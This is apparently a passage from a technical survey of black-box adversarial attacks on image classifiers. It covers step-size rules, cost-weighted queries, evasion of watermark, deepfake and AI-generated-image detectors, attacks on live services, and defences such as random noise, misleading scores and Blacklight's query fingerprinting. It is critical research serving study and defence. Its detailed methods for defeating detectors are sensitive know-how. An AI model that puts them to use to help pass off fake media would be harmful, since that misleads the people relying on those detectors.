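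Averaged over the seven networks, DACES's distance was 21% smaller than HopSkipJump's. About nine tenths of that advantage came from the two robust ResNets, and the average gap on the other five networks was only 4%. On CIFAR-100, DACES came third on average, and its area was more than three times HopSkipJump's on three of the four networks.

DACES was fairly consistent across the ImageNet networks. Its worst result was 2.4 times its best, compared with 4.3 times for HopSkipJump and 9.1 times for CGBA. The evolutionary attack also had a ratio of 2.4, though its distances were larger. CGBA did well on ViT and poorly on ResNet-50, as Khine and colleagues also found, so the network can matter as much as the attack.

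DACES ran with tuned settings, while the attacks it was compared with kept their original ones. Duwe and colleagues tested how much tuning helped DACES, but the same tuning effort might also have improved HopSkipJump. The limit of 30,000 queries excludes any queries used for tuning.

### Learned controllers and program search

Automated configuration chooses the constants in a hand-written rule, whereas the learned controller for Square Attack, from 2021, replaces the rule. Its developers trained it on a CIFAR-10 classifier whose gradients they could compute. It then improved attacks on other classifiers, including ImageNet ones, without access to their gradients.

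Training the controller uses no queries to the eventual target, but it requires a classifier that the attacker owns. If that classifier does the same task as the target, the attacker could also use it as a substitute model, and Suya and colleagues' result suggests that this might save more queries than a better step rule. A fair comparison would let the baseline attack use the classifier in the same way.

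*AutoDA* ran its program search on a small, fast classifier and then tested the best programs on larger CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, where they still worked well. It kept the success-rate rule for setting the step size, so it doesn't show whether a better rule exists.

### When some answers cost more than others

The comparisons so far count every query equally. If the target is a content filter, however, an image that it flags may lead to a suspended account, while an image that passes costs the attacker very little. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, adapt label-only attacks to such cases. A query costs c* if the model returns the original class and 1 if it misclassifies the image:

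$$\text{total cost}=c^*N_{\text{original}}+N_{\text{misclassified}}$$

Binary search along a line returns a correct classification, the answer the attacker wants to avoid, about half the time. Salmani and colleagues' asymmetric search instead tests a point near the misclassified end, at a distance from that end of 1/(c* + 1) of the remaining interval. If the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere in that interval, the chance of a correct classification is also 1/(c* + 1).

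Suppose that c* = 9 and the boundary lies in one of 100 equal segments. The asymmetric search first tests the point a tenth of the way from the misclassified end. Nine times out of ten, this query costs 1 and rules out 10 segments. Otherwise it costs 9 and rules out 90. Repeating this until one segment is left gives the following average costs.

| Search | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Binary search | 32 |
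| Asymmetric search | 25 |
| One segment at a time from the misclassified end | 58 |

The last method gets at most one high-cost answer, but it needs so many low-cost ones that it makes sense only when c* is very large. Salmani and colleagues say that their split minimises the expected cost, but their theorem gives only an upper bound. In this example, testing about 18% of the way along each interval lowers the average cost slightly, from 25.4 to 24.7.

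The unequal weighting of queries also affects step halving. Suppose a halving search rejects three lengths and accepts the fourth, which is an eighth of the first. Each rejected length returns the original class and counts as c* = 9, while the accepted length counts as 1, so the total is 28. If every shorter step also works, an attacker who starts at 1/64 of the first length and keeps doubling it will have four lengths accepted and the fifth rejected, for a total of 13. Both searches end with the same step.

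Salmani and colleagues also changed how attacks estimate directions. Their method, AGREST, moves the centre of the probes away from the boundary into the misclassified region, so that fewer probes return the correct label, the answer the attacker wants to avoid. It gives more weight to the probes that still return that label. The table shows median ℓ2 distances on the transformer network ViT-B/32. SurFree is a label-only attack that searches along arcs in random directions.

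| Attack | c* = 100, total cost 150,000: binary | Asymmetric | c* = 1,000, total cost 250,000: binary | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurFree | 5.13 | 3.68 | 16.12 | 6.35 |
| CGBA | 2.13 | 1.97 | 9.67 | 8.24 |
| CGBA with AGREST | 1.56 | 1.42 | 5.46 | 5.61 |

Within each row and cost ratio, only the search rule changes. This change matters most for SurFree, which uses no queries to estimate directions. The search makes up a smaller part of CGBA's query cost because CGBA also uses queries for those estimates. Once AGREST had lowered the cost of the estimates, the asymmetric search gave a small gain at one cost ratio and a small loss at the other.

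The HopSkipJump results on this network are harder to trust. Ordinary HopSkipJump ignores costs, so its distance should depend only on the number of queries. If half of its queries are high-cost, it made about 6,700 queries at c* = 2 and about 3,000 at c* = 100. Yet its median distance was larger with more queries, at 18.3 for c* = 2 compared with 4.21 for c* = 100. AGREST's apparent improvement from 18.3 to 2.7 at c* = 2 may therefore reflect a faulty baseline.

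AGREST adds a setting that controls how the shift of the probes changes over the run. Salmani and colleagues chose it for each attack by trying several values on 20 images with c* = 1,000. With a cost budget of 250,000 per image, each value took 5 million to test. Spread over the 500 test images, that adds 10,000 per image, or 4% of the budget. The published distances don't account for this tuning.

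### Testing a step rule on its own

To compare step rules fairly, a tester can start by running one attack and saving the current image and the estimated direction at several iterations. The tester then applies each rule to these saved states and counts the queries it uses to try step sizes. This shows which rule chooses the better single step, but a step also determines where the attack makes its next estimate. The tester therefore also needs full runs of each rule, with the same starting images, random seeds, number of probes per estimate and total query budget.

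When two step-size rules are compared, each should get the same amount of tuning, on images and networks that are not in the test. Any queries sent to the target during tuning count towards the attack's query count. The perturbation budget has to be small enough that neither rule succeeds on every image. Comparing the rules image by image removes much of the variation that *BlackboxBench* found.

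For HopSkipJump, this would mean adding a run that uses the √t rule without halving, which Chen and colleagues' ablation lacked, and a run with a constant step that the tester had tuned just as carefully.

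## Tests on detectors and live services

Researchers have tested step rules mostly on image classifiers with ten or 1,000 classes. A detector has two classes and one threshold, which changes how an attack starts, how much the attacker can learn from the scores and what a success rate means.

Many detectors compute a raw score z and convert it to a probability p that the input is, for example, generated:

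$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad \frac{dp}{dz}=p(1-p)$$

The sigmoid that converts a detector's logit z into a probability has a slope of 0.1 at z = 2 but only 0.00005 at z = 10, so when a detector is very confident, changes to the image barely move the probability. Rounding makes this worse, since a service that reports two decimals returns 1.00 for every z above 5.3.

Saturated scores can also make a model look safer than it is. Brendel and colleagues describe how this happened with defensive distillation, which made the raw scores so large that the probabilities settled at 0 and 1. The success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from nearly 100% to 0.5%, but the same attacks succeeded almost every time when researchers ran them on the raw scores.

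Random noise is a less reliable starting point for a label-only attack on a two-class detector than on a classifier with many classes. With 1,000 classes, the attacker can start from noise that the model puts in any of the 999 other classes, but a detector may put all noise in the class that the attacker is trying to leave. The attacker then has to start from an ordinary image of the other class.

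An attack success rate near 50% on a detector is ambiguous. If half the test images are real and half are generated, the attack may have worked on half of each kind, or on all of one kind and none of the other.

### Watermark detectors

A watermark detector checks whether an image carries a hidden mark, often to trace illegal copies. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020), in *SurFree*, point out that watermarking researchers had already published all the components of modern label-only attacks, in papers dating back to 1997: binary search to reach the decision boundary, gradient estimation there from yes-or-no answers, and a reduction in the number of dimensions to search. Maho and colleagues consider HopSkipJump very similar to the 2006 Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack. A 2007 watermark attack tried random directions without estimating a gradient, as the Boundary Attack did ten years later. According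 to Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017), in *Fraternal Twins*, researchers in watermarking and adversarial machine learning had developed similar attacks and defences without noticing each other's work.

On the simplest watermark detector, the attacker hardly needs a step rule. Suppose the detector multiplies the pixel values by a secret pattern w and finds the mark when w·x exceeds a threshold τ. Let m = w·x − τ be the margin of a marked image close to the boundary. If changing value i alone by t_i brings the image to the boundary, then

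$$w_i=-\frac{m}{t_i}$$

Measuring this distance for every value reveals the pattern up to a common factor. For a grey image of 128 × 128 pixels, that takes 16,384 line searches, or about 115,000 queries at seven per search. The smallest change that removes the mark is then −(m/‖w‖²)w. Because the boundary is flat, one binary search along that direction finds the right length.

A higher detection threshold reduces the change needed to remove the mark. Suppose the scores of unmarked images follow a standard normal distribution, and a marked image scores 10. A threshold of 3.1 wrongly flags one unmarked image in a thousand, and a threshold of 4.75 wrongly flags one in a million. Raising the threshold from 3.1 to 4.75 reduces the change needed by 24%.

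Quiring and colleagues ran the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack against a detector of this linear kind, using 50 greyscale images. Without other information, the attack first finds a point on the boundary by moving a long way in a random direction or by turning pixels grey one after another, so the images no longer look like photographs. The researchers added a check that measured how far each query was from ordinary variations of the marked image, such as brighter or compressed copies, and gave random answers to queries that were too far away. With a suitable cut-off, the mark usually survived and the attacked images had much lower quality. With a looser cut-off, the attack worked again. The experiment doesn't cover an attacker who can start close to the original image.

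SurFree returns to random directions and, for each one, tries several angles on both sides of the line to the original image, from the largest to the smallest. If an angle produces an adversarial image, binary search refines it. If none does, the attack reduces the largest angle for the next direction. After 500 queries on ImageNet, SurFree had found adversarial examples within an ℓ2 distance of 10 from the original for 44% of images, compared with 13% for HopSkipJump.

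In older watermarking papers, an oracle attack queries the detector. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (2026) uses the term for attacks by someone who can't query the detector and relies on a stand-in for its output. It tests two attacks in this setting. One follows the gradient of a model that scores images and stops after a fixed number of iterations. The other uses the stand-in to decide when to stop. The paper also considers attackers who might regenerate the image with a diffusion model but have no feedback to help them choose the number of steps.

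### Deepfake detectors that return probabilities

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Deepfakes*, attacked XceptionNet and MesoNet, two detectors that examine videos frame by frame. The test data came from FaceForensics++, a collection of videos with manipulated faces, and included 70 videos for each of four manipulation methods. The attacker knew how the system located faces and could see the probabilities it assigned to "real" and "fake", but not the network's gradients.

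The black-box attack was based on NES and used 20 samples per gradient estimate. Each sign step changed every pixel value by 1 level, and the attack ran for at most 100 iterations within a budget of 16 levels. A robust version used 80 samples and averaged over blurred, noisy, shifted and resized copies so that the result would survive video compression. The table shows the share of frames that the detector classified as real.

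| Attack | Queries per frame | XceptionNet: uncompressed | Compressed | MesoNet: uncompressed | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | none | 99.9% | 58.5% | 98.2% | 92.7% |
| NES | 985 | 94.7% | 63.7% | 85.9% | 78.2% |
| NES, robust version | 2,153 | 96.2% | 83.9% | 86.4% | 78.3% |

The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for the basic NES attack on uncompressed video, 97.0% and 86.7%.

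Hussain and colleagues never varied the step size, but the distances they measured were much larger when the attack used noisy gradient estimates. With the true gradient, the largest change to any value of an XceptionNet frame averaged 0.004 on a scale of 0 to 1, which is a single step. With NES it averaged 0.045, or between 11 and 12 steps, and on MesoNet it averaged 0.063, the entire budget. These figures overstate the change to a typical value. When signs are nearly random, a few of the many thousands of values still move the same way at almost every step, so the largest change mostly reflects the number of steps taken until it reaches the budget.

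A third detector examined seven frames at a time. The basic NES attack fooled it on 88.0% of uncompressed sequences but only 24.4% of compressed ones, and the robust version raised the rate on compressed sequences to 51.0%. A defender who tested this detector on uncompressed frames would therefore have greatly overestimated the threat from the basic attack.

### Generated-image detectors that return only a label

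Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FBA2D*, tested label-only attacks on nine detectors of AI-generated images. They used images from ProGAN, an older generator, in the Synthetic LSUN dataset and images from Stable Diffusion in the GenImage dataset. Every attack had a stated limit of 500 queries and succeeded if the root-mean-square change stayed below 0.1, 0.05 (about 13 pixel levels) or 0.01 (about 2.5 pixel levels) on a scale of 0 to 1.

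FBA2D builds on the Triangle Attack, which works on an image's frequency components. The original image, the current image and the next candidate form a triangle. If α is the angle at the candidate and β the angle at the original, the new distance D′ follows from the current distance D:

$$D'=D\,\frac{\sin(\alpha+\beta)}{\sin\alpha}$$

At α = 90° this distance is D cos β, so the candidate lies on the same semicircle that CGBA searches. With β at its minimum of 11.25°, an accepted candidate reduces the distance by 1.9%. Raising α to 95° increases the reduction to 3.6% but makes the candidate less likely to be misclassified.

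The attack finds β by bisection and adjusts α with a kind of success-rate rule, adding a fixed amount γ after a success and subtracting λγ after a failure. Between its limits, α stays constant on average when the success rate is λ/(1 + λ). A λ of 1/4 would give the one-fifth rule. Chen, Li and colleagues don't compare their rule with any other.

The attack failed almost every time when it started from random noise. FBA2D instead makes a starting image by attacking a substitute detector for ten iterations and averaging the last five images. It then uses one query to check whether this image fools the target. If it doesn't, the attack starts from an image of the other class. The table gives success rates at the two stricter thresholds.

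| Detector and data | HopSkipJump: 0.05 | 0.01 | Triangle Attack: 0.05 | 0.01 | FBA2D: 0.05 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot, LSUN | 51% | 0.4% | 67% | 31% | 97% | 91% |
| ViT, LSUN | 66% | 7% | 99% | 73% | 100% | 78% |
| EfficientNet, LSUN | 34% | 2% | 56% | 18% | 72% | 49% |
| CNNSpot, GenImage | 41% | 6% | 69% | 22% | 70% | 31% |
| ViT, GenImage | 28% | 7% | 76% | 37% | 74% | 31% |
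| EfficientNet, GenImage | 49% | 5% | 57% | 11% | 85% | 37% |

The substitute gives FBA2D a large advantage at the looser thresholds. Its starting image differs from the original by at most 8 levels per value, or 0.031, so if that image fools the target, the attack succeeds at the 0.05 threshold before it takes a step. Only the results at 0.01 measure much of the search that follows, and even that comparison is uneven because the rival attacks had no substitute. On GenImage with ViT, the plain Triangle Attack did better than FBA2D at all three thresholds.

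FBA2D found generated images much easier to attack than real ones. On CNNSpot, a version of the attack that changed only the lowest 20% of frequencies fooled the detector on all generated images at the 0.05 threshold, but on only 18% of real ones. Changing the lowest 10% and highest 10% instead raised the success rate on real images to 54%.

This difference between classes may explain why ADBA succeeded on 48% to 50% of LSUN images for every detector at the loosest threshold. ADBA starts by raising all pixel values. If the detectors give all brightened images the same label, the attack would succeed on one class and fail on the other.

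Some of the figures are hard to trust. On GenImage at the loosest threshold, all five rival attacks have success rates 1.3 or 1.4 percentage points lower on the detector PatchCraft than on Swin Transformer. The gap from Swin Transformer is exactly 0.7 points for all five on the detector AIDE and exactly 0.4 on Effort. Separate runs on four detectors would rarely produce such regular gaps. The appendix also lists average query counts of 501 to 728 for FBA2D, above the stated limit of 500.

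### Attacks that never query the detector

*Vulnerabilities in AI-generated Image Detection* (Diao, Zhai and colleagues, 2024) studies transfer attacks on 17 detectors. Its attack, FPBA, averages gradients over random changes to the image's frequencies and over three small networks attached to the substitute model. FPBA and the standard iterative attacks took ten steps of 2 levels each within a budget of 8 levels. The next table shows the main results, averaged over two substitutes and two datasets.

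| Attack | Success on the substitute | Success on other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 66.2% | 24.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 66.2% | 27.2% |
| PGD | 93.1% | 42.1% |
| FPBA | 99.6% | 50.5% |

I-FGSM and PGD used the same step size, budget and number of iterations. In their standard forms, they differ only in that PGD starts from a random point near the original image. Saturation would explain why the random start matters so much. If the detector is so confident that the gradient at the original image is zero, I-FGSM never moves, whatever its step size, and MI-FGSM's momentum has nothing to accumulate. A random start can take the image to a point where the gradient is no longer zero. I-FGSM and MI-FGSM had almost identical success rates on each substitute, which fits this explanation.

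Success rates again differed widely between generated and real images, which the average over both classes doesn't show. With CNNSpot as the substitute, FPBA succeeded on 50.2% of images overall against the detector LGrad, but on 85.8% of generated images and 14.6% of real ones. The rate for generated images matters to someone who wants to pass them off as real. Against UnivFD, which uses general image features from the CLIP model, FPBA succeeded on only 1.7% of generated images and 31.5% of real ones.

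Competitions test transfer against detectors that the attacker may not know. The 2025 ACM Multimedia conference included AADD-2025, a challenge on attacking deepfake detectors. *MIG-COW* (2026) describes its data as 693 high-quality and 710 low-quality fake images, while *ARMOR++* (2026) counts 713 low-quality images. The official score combines the number of detectors fooled with similarity to the original images. An attacker who takes longer steps and uses more of the perturbation budget may therefore fool more detectors but score lower.

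The ImageCLEF deepfake task, a 2026 contest, shows how much an attack's success can depend on the choice of detectors. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports that one team's images received official evasion scores of 0.90 against the organisers' detectors but only 0.58 against those built by other participants. The contest gave the participants' detectors 70% of the weight and multiplied the combined score by image quality, for a final score of 0.42.

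### Live services

Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on two models that Clarifai offered online. One recognised more than 500 brands and the other more than 10,000 celebrities. The service returned confidence scores, but the attack used only the top name. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave a different name or none.

The published examples cover five images per model. A few of the changes were as small as those on ImageNet networks, well under one pixel level on average. Most had a mean squared change between 0.001 and 0.01, equivalent to 8 to 25 levels, and some showed slightly visible noise. The paper gives no query counts for Clarifai, so it's unclear whether these models were harder to fool or the attacks stopped earlier.

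Ilyas and colleagues made the first targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision. The service recognized several thousand classes but had no public list of them. Each query returned at most ten classes, with scores that didn't add up to one. They used their partial-information attack, which chooses the step size by a backtracking search. The result showed that the method could work without full probabilities, but they did not compare step rules in this test.

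The table compares the cost of attacks from other tests at $2.40 per thousand queries, the 2018 Clarifai price that Ilyas and colleagues quoted. The video in the table has 425 frames, the average length in the test set of Hussain and colleagues.

| Attack | Queries | Cost beyond the first 2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| FBA2D, at its stated limit | 500 | $0 |
| NES with all probabilities, median | 11,550 | $22 |
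| NES with the top probability only, median | 49,624 | $113 |
| NES on one deepfake video | 419,000 | $1,000 |
| Boundary Attack on ResNet-50, average | 1.2 million | $2,874 |
| Label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues, median | 2.7 million | $6,474 |

An attacker who takes steps half as long as possible might pay up to twice as much for queries. Time can matter more than money. At ten queries a second, 1.2 million queries take 33 hours, and a service may limit the query rate or flag repeated queries long before then.

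*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) applies GCG, an iterative attack, to a malware detector in production use. At each step, GCG uses gradients to find promising positions and new values, then tests a set of candidates and keeps the best. Testing more candidates per step helped only up to a point, because the attack had already used the gradient to find the important positions. The paper also considers an attacker without gradients, who would choose the candidates at random.

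Live tests include the resizing, compression and rate limits that a laboratory copy may lack, but they usually cover few cases. If an attack succeeds on five randomly chosen images out of five, its true success rate could be as low as 55% at the 95% confidence level. Examples that researchers select for publication are even weaker evidence. The operator can also replace the model or move the threshold without notice, so a difference between two step rules tested a week apart may come from a change in the service. A tester can reduce this risk by alternating the rules and resending a few fixed images to check for changes. With a laboratory detector, the tester can repeat the attack under identical conditions and compare each gradient estimate with the true gradient.

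### What real attackers do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of such attacks outside research. They found no incident involving adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They then studied a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, it gave uncertain scores to about 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers closely examined a small subset and found evasion techniques known for decades. The paper's website has screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

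This sample would be a good place to find attacks like HopSkipJump, which finish close to the decision boundary. It would not include a page that an attacker had pushed far enough across the boundary for the detector to confidently classify it as harmless. The researchers ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

Attackers can evade generated-image detectors just as easily by switching to a generator the detector wasn't trained on, which requires no queries and no step size. When Diao and colleagues trained CNNSpot on images from one version of Stable Diffusion, it recognised only 24.7% of images from Midjourney and 1.2% from a generator called ADM.

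Human expertise can also replace a search. In a 2021 contest on evading phishing detectors, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field. The winners were the last to submit, while the third-placed team was the first. Query counts do not include the time teams spend working on a solution. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, only three gave any cost in money, and none measured human effort.

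A deployed system may not give an attacker the quick answers that iterative attacks need. Facebook's spam detection, another of their case studies, combines several layers of machine learning and other techniques. The first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. The final decision depends on several layers and isn't immediate, so an attacker would struggle to tell which change caused it. A success-rate rule or line search would then have little feedback for choosing the step size.

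Later studies of real attacks also have limitations. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025), in *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, analysed messages that had got past every security layer at five companies over ten months. Recipients had reported these messages, so the sample leaves out any that fooled the recipients too. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient-based attacks are also impractical against network intrusion detectors, which outsiders can't normally query. However, it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that no real intruder has used gradients, so it adds no independent evidence on that point.

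Attacks may also have become easier since 2022. *ARMOR++* uses AI agents to coordinate several kinds of attack on deepfake detectors. If such tools reduce the expertise and time an attack requires, the lack of earlier incidents is weaker evidence of what attackers will do.

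## Experiments on models defended against queries

A model's owner can make black-box attacks harder without retraining, by changing how the model responds to queries. The three kinds of defence most relevant to step size add noise to each query, return misleading scores, or refuse queries that resemble earlier ones.

### Random noise on every query

Qin and colleagues studied Random Noise Defense (RND), which adds fresh Gaussian noise to each image before classifying it. If the noise on each value has standard deviation ν, a one-sided probe measures

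$$\frac{f(x+\mu u+\nu v_1)-f(x+\nu v_2)}{\mu}$$

where v₁ and v₂ are the defender's random draws. If the loss is nearly linear over these distances, the attacker's probe typically changes it by μG and the two noise draws change it by √2νG. The ratio ν/μ therefore determines how much of the measured difference is noise.

The attacker then needs a shorter update step as well. Adding the noise to the earlier derivation of the best step gives

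$$\eta^*=\frac{1}{L\left(1+\frac{d+1}{m}+\frac{2d}{m}\left(\frac{\nu}{\mu}\right)^2\right)}$$

When m is much smaller than d, the defence shortens the best step by a factor of about 1 + 2(ν/μ)² and increases the number of queries the attack needs by the same factor. This factor is 3 when ν equals μ and about 200 when ν is ten times μ.

Qin and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of queries that grows with (ν/μ + √2/2)², which gives similar factors of 5.8 and 229. Noise raises this bound and so weakens the attacker's guarantee, but an upper bound doesn't prove that any attack becomes slower.

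An attacker can respond by probing further away. On a CIFAR-10 network, NES almost never failed when ν and μ were both 0.01. According to Qin and colleagues, earlier studies overestimated the effect of small noise because they didn't consider wider probes. But curvature error limits how much wider probes help. When μ rose from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet, Bandits' failure rate rose from 5.0% to 25.7%, and NES's rose similarly.

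Random search has a similar problem, because noise can make a bad trial look good. With Gaussian trials on a nearly linear loss, the chance of a wrong decision is

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{\sqrt2\,\nu}{\mu}\right)$$

This is 30% when ν equals μ and 48% when ν is ten times μ, which is close to tossing a coin.

An attacker can also send each query several times and average the answers. With ν = 0.02 and a limit of 10,000 queries on ImageNet, averaging ten answers raised Square Attack's success rate from 65% to 83%. It lowered NES's rate from 24% to 22%, because the query limit then allowed fewer steps. Even with ten times as many queries, NES reached only 31%. However, NES probed at a radius of 0.001 in this test, a twentieth of the noise scale, which put it at a severe disadvantage.

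The main comparison is fairer because Qin and colleagues tuned the radius and the number of repeats for each attack. The table shows success rates on an ImageNet ResNet-50 within 10,000 queries.

| Defence | Accuracy on clean images | NES | Bandits | SimBA | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 100% | 98% | 72% | 100% |
| Noise of 0.02 | 73.0% | 76% | 46% | 39% | 90% |
| Noise of 0.05, after fine-tuning on noisy images | 71.2% | 58% | 40% | 24% | 85% |
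| Adversarial training | 61.6% | 28% | 58% | 35% | 84% |
| Adversarial training and noise of 0.05 | 58.2% | 14% | 19% | 5% | 61% |

With tuned settings, NES succeeded on 76% of images despite noise of 0.02, compared with 24% at the narrow radius, but the two tests may have used different networks.

The noise did little against Square Attack, whose steps shift whole blocks of values by up to 0.1. SimBA's original step changes only one value, by 0.2. If all the gradient's components have the same size, that step changes the loss on a 224 × 224 image by about 0.0005G, where G is the gradient's L2 norm. Noise of 0.02 changes the difference in loss between two queries by about 0.028G, or 55 times as much.

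### Scores that mislead

Averaging works against RND because random errors cancel. Javeri and colleagues designed a defence whose errors don't cancel, since it always returns the same altered scores for the same image. Their Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD), from October 2026, takes the attack loss f to be the top class's probability minus the runner-up's. Let P(x) be the model's true probabilities, P̃(x) the ones it returns, and f̃ the loss that the attacker computes from them. GCD tries to solve

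$$\min_{\tilde P}\ \nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla\tilde f(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|P(x)-\tilde P(x)\|_1\le\xi$$

The limit ξ on the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities was 0.5 in the experiments. If the product of the two gradients is negative, a small step that lowers f̃ raises f. GCD also keeps the top class unchanged, so the model's accuracy stays the same.

The problem cannot be solved exactly because the gradient of f̃ depends on the altered scores, which the optimisation has yet to determine. GCD therefore assumes that the class scores respond to each pixel as they did before. It uses those responses to calculate a target direction, then picks probabilities whose loss gradient matches that direction as closely as possible. This adds about 15% to the model's running time.

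On ImageNet, GCD changed the probabilities by 0.58 on average and by as much as 1.25, although the limit was 0.5. GCD rescales the probabilities and sometimes swaps two of them after the optimisation, which may explain the excess. RND changed them by an average of 0.11, so an honest user who relies on the confidence scores would be worse off with GCD than with RND.

The convergence theorem covers a version that returns the true scores with probability p and the altered ones otherwise. After T steps of a suitable fixed length, it gives

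$$\text{average of }\|\nabla f_\mu\|^2\ \le\ \frac{C}{p\sqrt T}-\frac{1-p}{p}\times\text{average of }\nabla f_\mu\cdot\nabla\tilde f_\mu$$

where f_μ and f̃_μ are the blurred losses that the probes measure, and C doesn't depend on T. The first term shrinks as the attack continues. If the gradients point in opposing directions on average, the second term is positive and extra steps needn't remove it. But this is again an upper bound, so the attacker loses a guarantee of convergence and may still succeed. The tested defence always returns altered scores, so p is zero and the bound in this form is undefined.

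### When the direction is wrong

No step length can rescue a direction that points the wrong way. If the loss is convex, then for every step η > 0

$$f(x-\eta g)\ \ge\ f(x)-\eta\,\nabla f\cdot g$$

When ∇f·g is negative, the right-hand side is greater than f(x), so both short and long steps raise the loss. A line search wouldn't reveal the problem, because it checks the returned scores, which may improve as expected. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so a long step might still land on a wrong answer by luck.

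A direction skewed from the true gradient is still useful. If the angle between them is ω and the curvature is the same in all directions, the best step along the skewed direction achieves cos²ω of the decrease that the true gradient would give, which is 41% at 50° and zero at 90°.

GCD mostly skews the direction without reversing it. On ten ImageNet images, Javeri and colleagues measured angles from 24.5° to 84.4°, many of them near 50°. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle stayed at about 25° to 28° during 100 iterations of Square Attack. At these angles the product of the gradients is positive, so the second term of the theorem lowers the bound.

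A second theorem covers random search. For very short trial steps, the attacker makes the wrong decision with a probability of at least ω/π, or 28% at 50°. For longer steps, the theorem lowers this bound to allow for curvature. With d = 3,072, L = 1 and G = 1 for both losses, the reduction exceeds 28% once μ passes about 0.0001, so the theorem gives no guarantee for Square Attack, whose steps are much longer.

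The measured effect is far larger than expected from the angles. Javeri and colleagues ran four attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 1,000 queries. They used Bandits, Square Attack, SignHunter (which searches for the signs of the gradient) and BruSLeAttack (which changes as few pixels as possible).

| Attack | No defence | RND, noise of 0.01 | GCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits, ℓ2 | 82.7% | 11.6% | 0.9% |
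| Bandits, ℓ∞ | 98.0% | 41.5% | 28.1% |
| Square Attack, ℓ2 | 87.8% | 24.9% | 4.2% |
| Square Attack, ℓ∞ | 99.4% | 80.5% | 30.7% |
| SignHunter, ℓ∞ | 99.0% | 66.5% | 14.5% |
| BruSLeAttack | 79.8% | 82.9% | 38.6% |

An average angle of 27° should make an attack only about 1.3 times slower. But Square Attack's success rate under the ℓ∞ budget fell by more than two thirds, and its successful runs took an average of 11 queries, compared with 112 on the undefended network. Most of the remaining successes must have come from the starting stripes or the first few squares, after which the search made little progress. Perhaps the search gets stuck at low points of the altered loss where the network still predicts the original class. Longer steps might then help, but the published tests don't vary the step size.

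On ImageNet, GCD reduced the success rate of Bandits under the ℓ∞ budget from 87.1% to 35.7% on ResNet-50 and from 76.5% to 21.9% on ViT-B/16. It also reduced the success rate of Square Attack on ViT-B/16 from 97.9% to 33.8%. AAA, an older defence that also alters the scores, reduced that rate further, to 26.7%.

Javeri and colleagues also tried two adaptive versions of Square Attack against GCD on ViT-B/16. One averages ten answers to each query, which can't help because GCD always gives the same answer to the same query. It succeeded on 24.0% of images. The other reverses its search direction when progress stalls, and it succeeded on 30.1%. The researchers take 30.1% as GCD's worst case, but the ordinary attack had already reached 33.8%. That is still lower than the worst cases for AAA (40.5%) and for a defence that rescales the scores at random (at least 36.2%).

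These tests leave out label-only attacks. Because GCD never changes the top class, HopSkipJump would get exactly the same answers with or without it.

### Remembering earlier queries

A stateful defence stores past queries and looks for new ones that resemble them. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) found that consecutive attack queries on ImageNet were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ordinary images.

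Blacklight stores a fingerprint of each queried image instead of the image itself. To make the fingerprint, it rounds pixel values into bins 50 levels wide, slides a window along the image, and hashes the contents at each position into a short code. It keeps 50 of these codes. If a new query shares more than 25 codes with any stored fingerprint, Blacklight flags it and the model refuses to answer.

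Small probes rarely change a fingerprint much. With a probing radius of 0.001, a typical value moves by about a quarter of a pixel level. If values are spread evenly within their bins, fewer than one in 200 moves to a different bin, and more than 90% of the 20-value windows used for CIFAR-10 stay the same.

Li, Shan and colleagues tested the Blacklight defence on four image datasets against score-based and label-based NES, the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and ECO, a score-based search. Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded, usually within seven queries, though the Boundary Attack took 19 to 48. It flagged 62% to 95% of the Boundary Attack's queries and at least 95% of those from the other attacks. The false alarm rate stayed below 0.1%. When the model rejected flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

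The share of queries a defence flags matters more than whether it ever detects the attack, because an attacker with many accounts can continue after a ban. An earlier stateful defence detected every attack on CIFAR-10 but flagged fewer than 2% of the attacks' queries, and persistent attackers still succeeded on 78% to 100% of images.

Raising the learning rate didn't hide the attacks from Blacklight. Li, Shan and colleagues raised it more than a thousandfold for NES and by up to a millionfold for HopSkipJump. Blacklight still detected every run, and the attacks' success rates fell to zero and 15% respectively. The researchers describe the learning rate as controlling the distance between queries during gradient estimation, but in NES it normally sets the update step. If they changed the update step, the result makes sense, because a longer step moves the centre of the next group of probes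 but leaves those probes close to one another.

An attacker with perfect gradients wouldn't need queries to estimate them. To simulate such an attacker, the researchers sent Blacklight the successive images from white-box attacks. Blacklight detected every Carlini–Wagner run, which averaged 6.3 queries, and 81% of PGD runs, which averaged 3.1.

### Judging the whole sequence

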